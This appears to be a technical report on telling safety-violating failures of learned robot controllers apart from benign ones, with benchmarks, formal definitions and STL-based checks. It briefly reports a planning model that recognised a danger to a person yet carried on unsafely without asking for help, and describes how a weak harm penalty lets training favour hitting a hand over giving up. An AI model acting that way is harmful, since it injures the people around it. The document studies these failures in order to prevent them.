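# Safety-violating and benign failures in learned robot controllers: telling them apart, predicting them under distribution shift, and preventing the harmful ones

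## Learned robot controllers and the conditions that make them fail

A learned robot controller, usually called a policy, is a neural network that turns sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into robot motions. Engineers train it on recorded examples, or by trial and error with a numerical reward, instead of programming each movement by hand. Such controllers can now fold clothes and sort car parts, but they also fail, and their failures vary greatly in severity. An arm may miss a grasp and give up, which wastes a few seconds, or it may swing into somebody's hand, injure them, and still finish its task. Most research on failure prediction concerns whether the robot will finish its task rather than whether it will hurt someone or damage something.

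Suppose an operator tells a robot arm to put a full mug of coffee on a shelf. An open laptop stands next to the mug, and a person's hand rests on the table nearby. A run (or rollout) is one attempt, from the first motion to success, failure or timeout. The arm can put the mug on the shelf without harming anything. If it leaves the mug on the table and harms nothing, the run is a benign failure. If it spills the coffee on the laptop, the run is a violating failure. If it hits the person's hand but still gets the mug onto the shelf, the run is an unsafe success.

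### How a controller learns and what it outputs

Most current controllers learn from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, perhaps fifty times, while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the network to assign a high probability to the command the person gave at each recorded image. This method, called behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Its training objective measures agreement with the demonstrator and contains no term for spilling something or hitting someone's hand. Most of the recordings show successful attempts, so they contain little information about what to do once a mug has begun to slip.

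The largest controllers of this kind are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates their breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also took in images and was trained to generate robot actions directly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, introduced in July 2026, controls a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

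Version 2.5 followed in November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 96% of attempts at sorting metal brackets in a Mercedes-Benz trial. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives a lower rate of 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, up from 29% for the earlier model. These figures count completed tasks, so they don't show what happened in the other runs or whether the robot bumped into anything during the successful ones.

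Nearly all of these controllers output an action chunk, a short sequence of commands computed from a single observation. A command might be a target position for the gripper a fraction of a second ahead. The robot executes part or all of the chunk, takes a new image and computes the next chunk. In a diffusion policy, the network learns to remove random noise added to demonstrated chunks. At run time, it starts from pure noise and turns this into a chunk that suits the current image over several passes. Flow matching is closely related, but the network outputs a direction for moving the noise step by step towards a usable chunk. Some VLA models, such as the openly available OpenVLA, instead produce their commands one token at a time, as a language model produces text.

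Because generation starts from noise, the same image can yield different chunks, one passing to the left of the laptop and another to the right. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) warns that a robot may collide with its surroundings when successive chunks conflict in this way. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found little such variety in the diffusion policies they trained, so how much this variety matters probably depends on the task and the demonstrations.

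### Why small errors grow

Unlike an image classifier's labels, a robot controller's motions determine the next image it receives, so a small mistake can lead to larger ones, a problem called compounding error. For example, if the gripper closes a few millimetres off center, the mug hangs at a tilt. Few demonstrations contain a tilted mug, so the next command is likely to be less accurate, and the tilt gets worse.

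Lazzati and colleagues proved that a robot arm's deviation from where the demonstrator would have it can double at every step. In their setting, if the arm is already off by a distance d, the resulting shift in what the controller observes can change its command by as much as d. The controller also has its own imitation error, e. The command can therefore add up to d + e to the existing deviation, making the new deviation as large as 2d + e. With an imitation error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the deviation can reach about a metre in twenty steps.

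Chunks slow this growth because all the commands in a chunk depend on the observation at its start, so deviations that arise within the chunk do not affect its later commands. A chunk of k commands turns a deviation of d into at most (k + 1)d + ke. Two chunks of ten commands cover the same twenty steps and end at most 0.12 mm off, provided the controller predicts the later commands in each chunk as accurately as the first. These are worst cases. For an arm that simply moves to each commanded position, the error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

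The same paper's chunked policies still succeeded far more often than its single-step policies, in 88.7% of runs against 19.8%, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Compounding error accounts for only some of that gap. Human demonstrators also pause, for instance to check their grip on a drawer handle before pulling, and a controller that receives only the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted. On a larger set of LIBERO tasks, policies that computed a new command at every step, but from an image several steps old, did at least as well as chunked ones. Much of the benefit of chunking therefore comes from acting on older images.

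This can be unsafe because, if the person reaches for the laptop while the arm is halfway through a chunk, the remaining commands are based on an image in which the path was clear. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses a remedy without this drawback, which is to add noise to the demonstrator's commands during recording so that the data include recoveries from small errors.

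### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a controller's training or test conditions and those it now operates in. An input unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models that do well on LIBERO, changing one aspect of the simulated scene at a time to measure the effect of the shift. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for three of them: OpenVLA, its later variant OpenVLA-OFT, and π0, which uses flow matching.

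| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |

**Lighting and background.** Switching on a lamp or spreading a patterned cloth under the mug severely degrades OpenVLA's performance but barely affects OpenVLA-OFT's. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little with the room's lighting. Newer models can be even more robust. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changed lighting lowered the performance of π0.5, the successor to π0, by only 0.8 percentage points.

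**New objects.** A controller can fail more often when a familiar object is replaced with a new one, such as a mug with a travel flask. In tests on a physical arm, *MAPS* (2025) replaced a Coke can with a Red Bull can and made similar substitutions in three other tasks. Average success fell from 40% to 22.5% for the baseline controller, and from 72.5% to 52.5% for one trained with the paper's method.

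**Changed geometry** includes a shelf that is ten centimetres higher or a camera that a cleaner has nudged. Changes like these produce the largest losses in the table. When Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, the performance of several models fell little, but it fell sharply when the target object was moved. This suggests that the models had learned where to reach more than what to reach for. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another benchmark, also varies the size of objects. Robustness to one shift does not carry over to another. A small model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* lost under two points to changes in lighting, background or image noise, but fell from about 89% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

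**Changed mass or friction.** A full mug is heavier than an empty one but can look the same from the side. *ALORE* (2026) trained a legged robot with an arm to move a chair on wheels, and the controller did worse with some objects that slid along the floor instead of rolling. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested seven VLA models with linear probes, simple classifiers that check whether a property can be read from a network's internal activity. Mass, friction and fragility were harder to read than an object's category or price. The robot's own mechanics can change too, and *RobustVLA* (2025) found that slight motor miscalibration or delay caused large failures later in the run.

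**New instructions.** Rewording an instruction did comparatively little damage in LIBERO-Plus because controllers can succeed while ignoring it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the arm still tended to go for the soup. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) likewise found that controllers picked up some object far more reliably than the one the instruction named. Adding "keep clear of the laptop" to an instruction may therefore change the robot's behavior very little.

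**People in the scene.** Unlike the laptop, a hand moves by itself, possibly during a run. None of the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus involves a person. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) comes somewhat closer by changing the simulated scene after the run begins. Google DeepMind assigns part of the problem to a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Parada, it detects people nearby and stops the robot if someone comes too close.

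Outside a simulator, distribution shifts are rarely labeled. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding controller on two physical arms, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganized, they tested it again with the shirt in the same starting positions, and it failed all 8 runs. A difference this large would occur by chance alone only about twice in a thousand times. They noticed the shift only because they had kept the starting positions fixed.

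### Unfamiliar inputs and failure

Learned controllers can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, so an OOD input is an imperfect warning of failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran OpenVLA 100 times on unaltered images and 100 times with a black rectangle covering part of the view. It failed 43 times on the unaltered images and 83 times with the rectangle. A perfect novelty detector, flagging every run with the rectangle and no others, would have caught 83 of the 126 failures, missed the other 43, and raised false alarms on 17 of the 74 successes.

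An unfamiliar input is harmless when the change does not affect the motion the robot needs to make, as with a new tablecloth that leaves the mug in plain view. A controller can also fail on familiar inputs, because the demonstrations may include few examples of the situation, a small error may grow later in the run, or the property that matters may be invisible. For example, the image of a full mug could closely match the training data while the weight in the gripper does not. Novelty also does not measure harm, since a strange tablecloth and a hand in the arm's path could receive the same novelty score.

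### Conformal prediction

Failure detectors usually produce a score that rises as a run looks more abnormal, and they need a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction can set that threshold from past scores so that the false alarm rate has a known bound.

Suppose we record one score for each of 99 successful runs of the mug task, such as the highest value reached during the run, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. We then score a new successful run under the same conditions. Here, "the same conditions" means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only lower that chance. The 5% limit holds however the scores are distributed and however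 good they are.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of 99 runs. For any particular set, the true rate is usually between 2% and 10%, and more runs narrow that range. It also matters whether alarms are measured per time step or per run. Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs on unaltered images. Their best monitor's warning was active for less than 3% of time steps, but it still went off 3.32 times per run.

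The bound limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. If the arm brushed the person's hand on its way to the shelf in some of the 99 runs labeled successful, the method treats those runs as normal. The guarantee also no longer holds once conditions change.

### World models

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe if it takes given actions. It typically compresses the current camera image into a list of numbers, predicts how those numbers change under a proposed command, and repeats the prediction for as many steps as needed. Some versions turn the predicted numbers back into video. A world model learns from recordings, whereas a conventional simulator relies on physical equations and a hand-built scene. An engineer can use a world model to check where a chunk would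 take the mug before the arm moves. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a newer family, world action models, which learn to predict the scene and choose actions together, though tying the predicted images to motions a robot can execute still takes robot data. Errors compound in these predictions too, because each predicted state is the input for the next. A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations also has few spills to learn from, so it may predict an upright mug on the shelf when the real one would tip onto the laptop.

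## Deciding which failures violate safety

An assessor can classify any run by asking whether the robot reached its goal and whether it broke a stated safety constraint at any moment. The second answer depends on which constraints were written down. An arm that nudges a box of tissues commits a violation only if a constraint forbids it, and a robot can hurt a person without committing a violation if nobody wrote a constraint that covers that harm.

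### Four outcomes

Together, the two answers give four possible outcomes. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 runs of the mug task in the room where engineers tested the arm, and 1,000 more after somebody raised the shelf and moved the camera.

| | Familiar conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 700 | 400 |
| Unsafe success | 150 | 100 |
| Benign failure | 110 | 420 |
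| Violating failure | 40 | 80 |
| Success rate | 85% | 50% |
| Violation rate | 19% | 18% |

The success rate falls by 35 percentage points while the violation rate barely changes, because most of the additional failures are harmless. In these, the arm reaches for the wrong spot, closes its gripper on nothing and times out. The shift could instead have turned 150 safe successes into unsafe ones, which would have left the success rate at 85% and raised the violation rate to 34%.

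The success rate and the violation rate together don't determine how many runs had each of the four outcomes. In familiar conditions, 850 of 1,000 runs succeed and 190 violate safety. At least 40 runs must do both, since 850 and 190 add up to 1,040, but as many as 190 could. An evaluation therefore needs a third figure, such as the number of unsafe successes.

Even a perfect failure predictor, which flags every run that will fail and no others, would miss many safety violations. In familiar conditions it would flag 150 runs and miss 150 of the 190 violations, because those happen in runs that succeed. After the shift it would catch 80 of the 180 violations, and 420 of its 500 alarms would be for harmless runs.

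*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated tasks around unsafe success. In one, a coffee can props up a bottle and the instruction is to move the can onto a plate. A controller that simply grabs the can knocks the bottle over, but the run still passes an ordinary success check. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for four controllers tested in simulation. Between 29% and 54% of each controller's failures also broke a constraint.

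A low violation rate can also come from inactivity. A robot that never moves would have 1,000 benign failures and no violations. Luo and colleagues therefore rank controllers by their rate of safe success. In the invented table, that rate is 70% before the shift and 40% after it.

### Success rates presented as safety

Some robotics papers call conditions "safe" when a robot usually completes its task in them. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran a scripted pick-and-place program on simulated arms while varying friction, weight and other conditions. The paper labels a region of conditions "safe" if at least 70% of runs succeed there and "danger" if fewer than 30% do. On one arm, a UR5e with a suction gripper, all 2,568 failures in 10,000 runs were missed grasps, so in any "danger" region that arm would usually pick up nothing. A region with 75% successes and 25% collisions would count as "safe",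 although the paper has zero tolerance for collisions. Each run also receives only one label, so a run cannot count as both a success and a collision.

Names can mislead in the same way. *FailSafe* (2025) trains models to recover from failures, but it defines failures as position errors, rotation errors and failures to move, regardless of whether anything was harmed. *EqC* (2026) trains its failure detector on labels that depend only on the task's outcome. Failed runs are labeled as needing human intervention, and successful runs as not needing it. This has an advantage over a novelty detector because it avoids false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the robot handles well. But if the arm hits the person's hand and then shelves the mug, that run is also labeled as not needing intervention.

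Sorting failures by cause doesn't separate harmful failures from benign ones either. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43% of failures in its tests involved a decision error, with the robot choosing the wrong target in 24% and losing track of the task's order or progress in 19%. Physical execution accounted for another 53%, and violations of a task constraint for 0.3%. A robot that chooses the wrong target may lift a second mug or one that somebody is drinking from. Someone deciding whether to deploy the controller therefore needs to know the consequences of its failures as well as the causes an engineer would need to repair it.

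Reliability still matters, since a robot that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to hurt somebody. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. The same error rate could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of long manipulation tasks, accepts reliability or robustness as evidence of safety only where a study ties it to a reduction in some hazard.

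### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) similarly divides what one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport later described these as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. "The arm never touches the hand" is a safety property, and "the mug eventually reaches the shelf" is a liveness property.

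Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state forever if the run stops, and a property as the set of runs that have it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many states, from which it violates the property however it continues.

If the arm touches the hand at step 40, those first 40 steps are enough to show that the run violates safety, because nothing the arm does later can undo the contact. With a liveness property, such as eventually putting the mug on the shelf, any finite sequence of steps can still be continued into a run that satisfies the property, even if the arm has already fumbled for ten minutes.

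A finite recording can therefore prove that a robot violated a safety property, provided the sensors captured the relevant moment, but it can never prove that a robot violated a liveness property. Benchmarks avoid this problem by setting a time limit, which by this definition turns the requirement into a safety property. If the mug must reach the shelf within 60 seconds, nothing the robot does after 60 seconds can make up for missing the deadline. Alpern and Schneider also classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property, even though a deadlocked program may hurt nobody. The formal definition only identifies requirements whose violation a finite recording can reveal, so somebody still has to decide which of them protect people or things.

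Roboticists often use "safety" and "liveness" more loosely. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) define safety as staying out of a set of states and liveness as reaching one, even with a deadline, as when a rocket must reach its landing pad within a second. They also compute the states from which a system will enter the forbidden set whatever its controller does. A mug that has tipped past its balance point is in such a state before any coffee lands on the laptop, so a component that waits for the violation would act too late.

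Most instructions mix both kinds of property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose P is "put the mug on the shelf without touching the hand". Let Q contain every run that never reaches a point from which P is impossible, and let L contain every run that is in P or outside Q. Then Q is a safety property, and the runs in both Q and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every beginning of a run has a continuation in L. If the beginning can still lead to P, it has a continuation in P, and if it can't, all its continuations are outside Q. Touching the hand takes a run out of Q, but so does smashing the mug, because the arm can then no longer shelve it, so a run can violate Q without harming anyone.

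When an evaluator checks a run can also affect whether it counts as safe. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) labels a run safe or unsafe by its final state. If a knife came too close to a hand halfway through but was far away at the end, the run would count as safe. In some tasks, Luo and colleagues monitor contacts and clearances during the motion. In others, they keep the simulation going for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal to see whether an object rolls off or tips over.

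### Dangerous and safe failures in standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses "dangerous failure" and "safe failure" in a narrower sense, for failures of equipment that protects people, such as a light barrier that halts a machine when somebody reaches in. As Iddir (2015) paraphrases the definitions in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, a failure is dangerous if it could put the protective system in a dangerous state or stop it from doing its job, and safe if it could do neither.

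The 2010 edition narrowed the second category. According to *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineer's article published by the chip maker Analog Devices, a failure now counts as safe only if it sends the system to a safe state or makes that more likely. Failures with no direct effect on the protection have their own category. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 stayed closer to the 1998 wording, so a fault can be safe under one standard and not under the other. The article's example is a toxic gas meter that reads 1% low because one bit is stuck. The error is within the meter's stated accuracy of 2%, but the article argues that it is dangerous because it makes a missed alarm more likely.

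Suppose a separate component halts the robot arm whenever a hand comes near. Failing to detect a hand is a dangerous failure, while halting the arm because of a shadow is a safe one, even though it ruins the run. A missed grasp is neither, as long as the learned controller has no part in protecting people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the final draft of a revision of ISO 13849-1, allows the parts that perform safety functions to be separate from a machine's control system or an integral part of it. If only the learned controller keeps the arm away from people, its errors become a matter for functional safety. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the vocabulary for the next edition of IEC 61508, adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

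An annex to the ISO draft also grades risks by how severe an injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid or limit the harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) instead compares the harm from a failure with the benefit of correct service. In a minor, or benign, failure the two are of similar size, while in a catastrophic failure the harm is orders of magnitude greater. If a robot ruins a laptop while shelving a mug, the harm far exceeds the benefit of saving somebody a few steps.

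### Keeping reward and cost apart

Engineers who train a controller with a numerical reward must decide whether to include harm in the same score as success. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 point for shelving a mug and loses half a point for hitting a person's hand. An unsafe success then scores 0.5 and a benign failure scores 0, so training favors hitting the hand over giving up. A penalty of 10 points reverses that preference for a single run, but extra successes can still outweigh a hit over many runs. A controller that shelves eleven more mugs and hits the hand one more time gets a higher total score.

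A constrained Markov decision process separates safety-violating failures from benign ones. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. The constrained version adds a cost for every step and a budget d. The goal of training is the controller with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d, so extra successes cannot make up for exceeding the budget.

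However, the budget limits an average. If every run with a violation has a cost of 1, the average costs in the invented table are 0.19 and 0.18, and a budget of 0.2 would accept both. That would allow a violation in almost one run in five, and a light touch would count as much as a burn. Engineers can set separate budgets for the hand and the laptop, or a budget of zero for injuries. Lyu and colleagues also object that such methods assume somebody has already specified the hazards in terms the controller or its state description can represent. If the camera misses the hand, a cost based on the camera's estimate of the hand's position stays at zero even when the arm hits the hand.

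### Physical and semantic safety

Limits on speed or contact force apply to any object, but some hazards depend on what an object is or what an instruction means. The survey by Kim and colleagues defines physical safety as preventing harm to people, objects, the robot and its surroundings. Semantic safety covers hazards that come from harmful instructions, misunderstood goals, false assumptions about what an object can do, or omitted constraints. For example, pouring water beside a potted plant is harmless, but the same motion is dangerous if a live power strip lies next to the pot.

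The survey adds procedural safety, which concerns the order of steps and whether the robot can still recover, and operational safety, which concerns situations where the robot should no longer continue on its own. It also counts unrecoverable task states as safety failures. Under this report's definitions, however, a robot that glues the wrong two parts together has failed benignly unless a constraint protects the parts.

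A robot can recognize a hazard and still fail to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues tested five large models that plan a robot's actions from instructions and images. In one cutting task, GPT-4o mini identified the danger to a person in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely.

### Hard cases

A robot arm clearing a sink might drop a sponge on one run and a knife on the next, losing its grip in exactly the same way. A log of causes would record two identical failures. Dropping the sponge is benign. Dropping the knife is harder to classify, because the knife may land in the sink, on a foot, or on the floor ten centimetres from the foot. The near miss would not violate a constraint against cutting anyone, although only luck prevented an injury. It would violate a constraint against carrying a knife above a person, but so would runs in which the arm never lost its grip.

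Luo and colleagues use both approaches. In their example of a hammer placed in a bin with a fragile object, safety depends on the hammer's path, its clearance, any contact and where everything comes to rest. For some other tasks, they forbid the robot to carry a heavy object above a fragile one, whether or not anything falls. The stricter rule seems right for knives near people, because a rule that records a violation only after a cut is too late to prevent the injury. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) offer a graded alternative. They estimate how likely a failing robot is to hit something and how bad the result would be, so that the robot can choose a route on which a failure would do little damage.

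Stopping is safe only in some situations. If a robot freezes while holding a hot pan over a flame, the oil may catch fire. A collision rule would still classify the run as a benign timeout, as would an engineer who treats every stop as a safe state. Requiring that "the robot eventually puts the pan down" doesn't solve this, because that is a liveness property, and no finite recording can show that the robot violated it. A safety rule against harmful inaction therefore needs a deadline that an assessor can check, such as "the pan leaves the flame within two minutes."

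A delivery robot that times out in a doorway is usually a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if it blocks people who need to leave in a hurry. Those people may have nothing to do with the delivery, and the danger begins after the recorded run has ended. Luo and colleagues' five-second wait would be too short to catch this, and it starts only after a success. A constraint could forbid the robot from blocking an escape route for more than a few seconds, including any time after a timeout.

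Some instructions are harmful in themselves. Five of the 23 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark have goals that violate safety, such as cutting a battery with a knife. A robot that carries out such an instruction produces an unsafe success. A refusal is a benign failure, which is the desired result but lowers the robot's success rate. Evaluators should therefore report these tasks separately. Zhang and colleagues give no credit for safe success when a robot refuses a task it could complete safely, since otherwise a robot that refused everything would look excellent.

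A robot can also break a safety rule without injuring anyone. A driverless car that enters a lane closed for construction, finds nobody there and drives out again has still violated a constraint to stay out of closed lanes. Such violations are worth counting because a workplace may see no injuries in months of testing, while breaches of a well-chosen rule show up much sooner. An assessor should still count them separately from injuries. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that its safety rate measures compliance with the applicable rules and does not certify physical safety.

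### What a constraint must name

These cases suggest that a usable constraint has to name who or what it protects, the context in which it applies, how severe an effect counts, and whether anyone can undo the harm. For the mug task, with invented limits, three constraints might look like this:

| Protected | Context | Limit | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's hand | The whole run and the time after it | No contact | Not always |
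| The laptop | While the mug holds liquid | No tilt above 15°, and no path over the laptop | Often not |
| A box of tissues | The whole run | No displacement above 5 cm | Yes |

Identifying who or what a set of safety criteria protects shows what it leaves out. Fan and colleagues' simulated scenes contain no people, and their eight families of constraints cover things such as furniture, nearby objects and the robot's own joints, so a controller could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous beside a person. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 defined harm as injury to people, including injury resulting from damage to property, so spilling coffee on a laptop would have counted only if it led to someone being hurt.

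The context prevents a constraint from forbidding the task itself. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a carried object to 15° as a proxy for spilling, but they drop that limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. Their exemptions last for the whole run, so if the robot also carries something else during the task, the check can miss a dangerous tilt of that object. Contact constraints also need a context, because the gripper must touch the mug but the mug must not touch the laptop.

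A severity score separates marginal breaches from serious ones. Fan and colleagues set a contact limit of 200 newtons and treat 400 newtons as severe. They score a breach by dividing the excess force by 200 and capping the result at 1. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, whereas a yes-or-no check would count them the same. A severe tilt and a severe impact can both score 1 without being equally harmful, because the scores do not measure harm on a common scale across constraints.

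Finally, an operator should accept fewer violations when the harm is harder to undo. Every safety violation is irremediable in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because later events cannot remove it from the run, but a person can put the tissues back in seconds. An operator might reasonably tolerate that violation in one run out of twenty. For a burned hand or a ruined laptop, the limit should be close to zero, and the robot should stay well away from hands and laptops instead of relying on a good grip.

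## Checking recorded runs for safety violations

A constraint such as "no tilt above 15° while the mug holds liquid" is useful only if evaluators can check every run against it. People can watch a few hundred videos, but a comparison of many controllers may involve tens of thousands of runs. Evaluators therefore write programs that check the recordings for violations. This works well in simulation because simulators can record every object's position and the force of every contact, often 20 times a second.

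An engineer builds such a check in four steps:

1. Choose a signal, meaning a number that a program can read or calculate from the recording, such as the angle between the mug's axis and its starting direction.
2. Set a limit for the signal, here 15°.
3. Decide when the limit applies, here whenever the gripper holds the mug above the table.
4. Decide what must hold over time. The tilt has to stay below 15° throughout the carry, whereas the mug only has to come to rest at some point after the gripper lets go.

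### Limits on measured quantities

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as an angle or a force. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number. Words such as "and", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when they must be true. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), "always" means at every moment in a given interval, and "eventually" means at some moment in it.

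An STL check can also return a number called robustness, which measures how far a run stayed from breaking the requirement, or how far it went past the limit. A program calculates it from a few rules:

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| The signal is below the limit | The limit minus the signal |
| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
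| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| If A, then B | The larger of "not A" and B |
| Always A | The smallest value of A over time |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A over time |

Suppose the mug's tilt is 3°, 9°, 17° and 6° at four successive moments. With a limit of 15°, the margins are 12, 6, −2 and 9. The robustness of "always below 15°" is the smallest margin, −2, so the run broke the constraint by two degrees. According to *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), a run satisfies the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A run whose tilt peaked at 14.9° would pass with a robustness of 0.1, so an evaluator could see how close it came to the limit. Software such as *RTAMT* (2020) can calculate these values while the robot is moving.

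The sign of the robustness stays reliable when an evaluator joins several checks with "and", but its size becomes hard to interpret. If the arm tilts the mug 2° too far and pushes a bowl 4 mm too far, the combined robustness is −4, even though degrees and millimetres have no common scale.

### Eight checks for existing tasks

SafeVLA-Bench, which Fan and colleagues published in June 2026, applies STL checks to two simulated benchmarks, the tabletop tasks of LIBERO and the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365. It leaves the tasks as they are, unlike SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the scenes. Its eight families of checks use limits that Fan and colleagues fixed before they tested any controller:

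| What the program checks | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the arm or gripper on furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people |
| Force of a held object on furniture | 200 N | The same specification |
| Force of any contact | 200 N | The same specification |
| Movement of an object that the task doesn't involve | 5 mm | The difference between touching and pushing |
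| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | A cautious stand-in for spilling |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | A sign of slipping before an obvious drop |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m | The rating of four joints on the Franka Panda arm |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None | The shape of the robot |

Some tasks require a motion that a check would forbid, such as the tilt of about 60° needed to slide a bottle into the wine rack. Fan and colleagues handle this with tags that describe each task, its objects and the signals the simulator records. A check applies only if the task has all the tags the check requires and none that rule it out. The wine-rack task has a tag that rules out the tilt check. For drawer-opening tasks, other tags rule out the checks on moved objects and on the arm's contact with furniture, because the arm must pull the drawer. Sealed cartons and empty bowls have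 no tilt check because they can't spill anything. Between three and seven of the eight checks apply to each task.

### Scoring severity

Fan and colleagues compare breaches measured in newtons, millimetres and degrees by choosing a "severe anchor" for each check, a value at which the breach is clearly serious. A breach with negative robustness r has a severity of −r / |S − L|, capped at 1, where L is the check's limit and S is its severe anchor. A run that stays within the limit scores 0.

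For contact forces, L is 200 N and S is 400 N, so 201 N scores 0.005 and 500 N scores 1. For pushing a bowl, L is 5 mm and S is 10 mm, so a 7 mm push scores 2/5, or 0.4. A run receives the score of its worst breach. If the arm pushed the bowl 7 mm and also hit a cupboard with 250 N, which scores 0.25, the run would score 0.4. The benchmark's Violation Severity Index is the average score over all runs, including the safe ones.

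This index probably understates the severity of tilts. The tilt check has the form "if the robot is carrying the object, then its tilt is below 15°". The robustness of this statement is the larger of the values for "the robot is not carrying the object" and "its tilt is below 15°". Fan and colleagues code yes-or-no signals as 1 or 0 and compare them with 0.5. If they treat carrying this way, the first value is −0.5 throughout the carry, so a tilt of 40° has a robustness of −0.5 instead of −25, and a severity of about 0.03 instead of 1. Their results fit this explanation. Doubling the tilt limit to 30° raised the average safety rate in the kitchen from 49.1% to 53.0%, but the average severity fell from 0.251 to 0.250. The sign of the robustness is still correct, so the fault would not affect the safety rates.

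### Success and safety in SafeVLA-Bench

Fan and colleagues tested 18 controllers on LIBERO, with 800 runs each, and nine on the kitchen tasks, with 900 runs each. Fifteen of the LIBERO controllers succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but each broke at least one constraint in 18% to 28% of its runs. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each controller's successful runs included a violation.

Controllers that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of kitchen runs and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in 43.1%, but their safety rates were similar, at 50.1% and 52.0%. Many of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's extra successes were therefore unsafe. Across both benchmarks, failed runs were still more likely to break a constraint (58%) than successful ones (22%).

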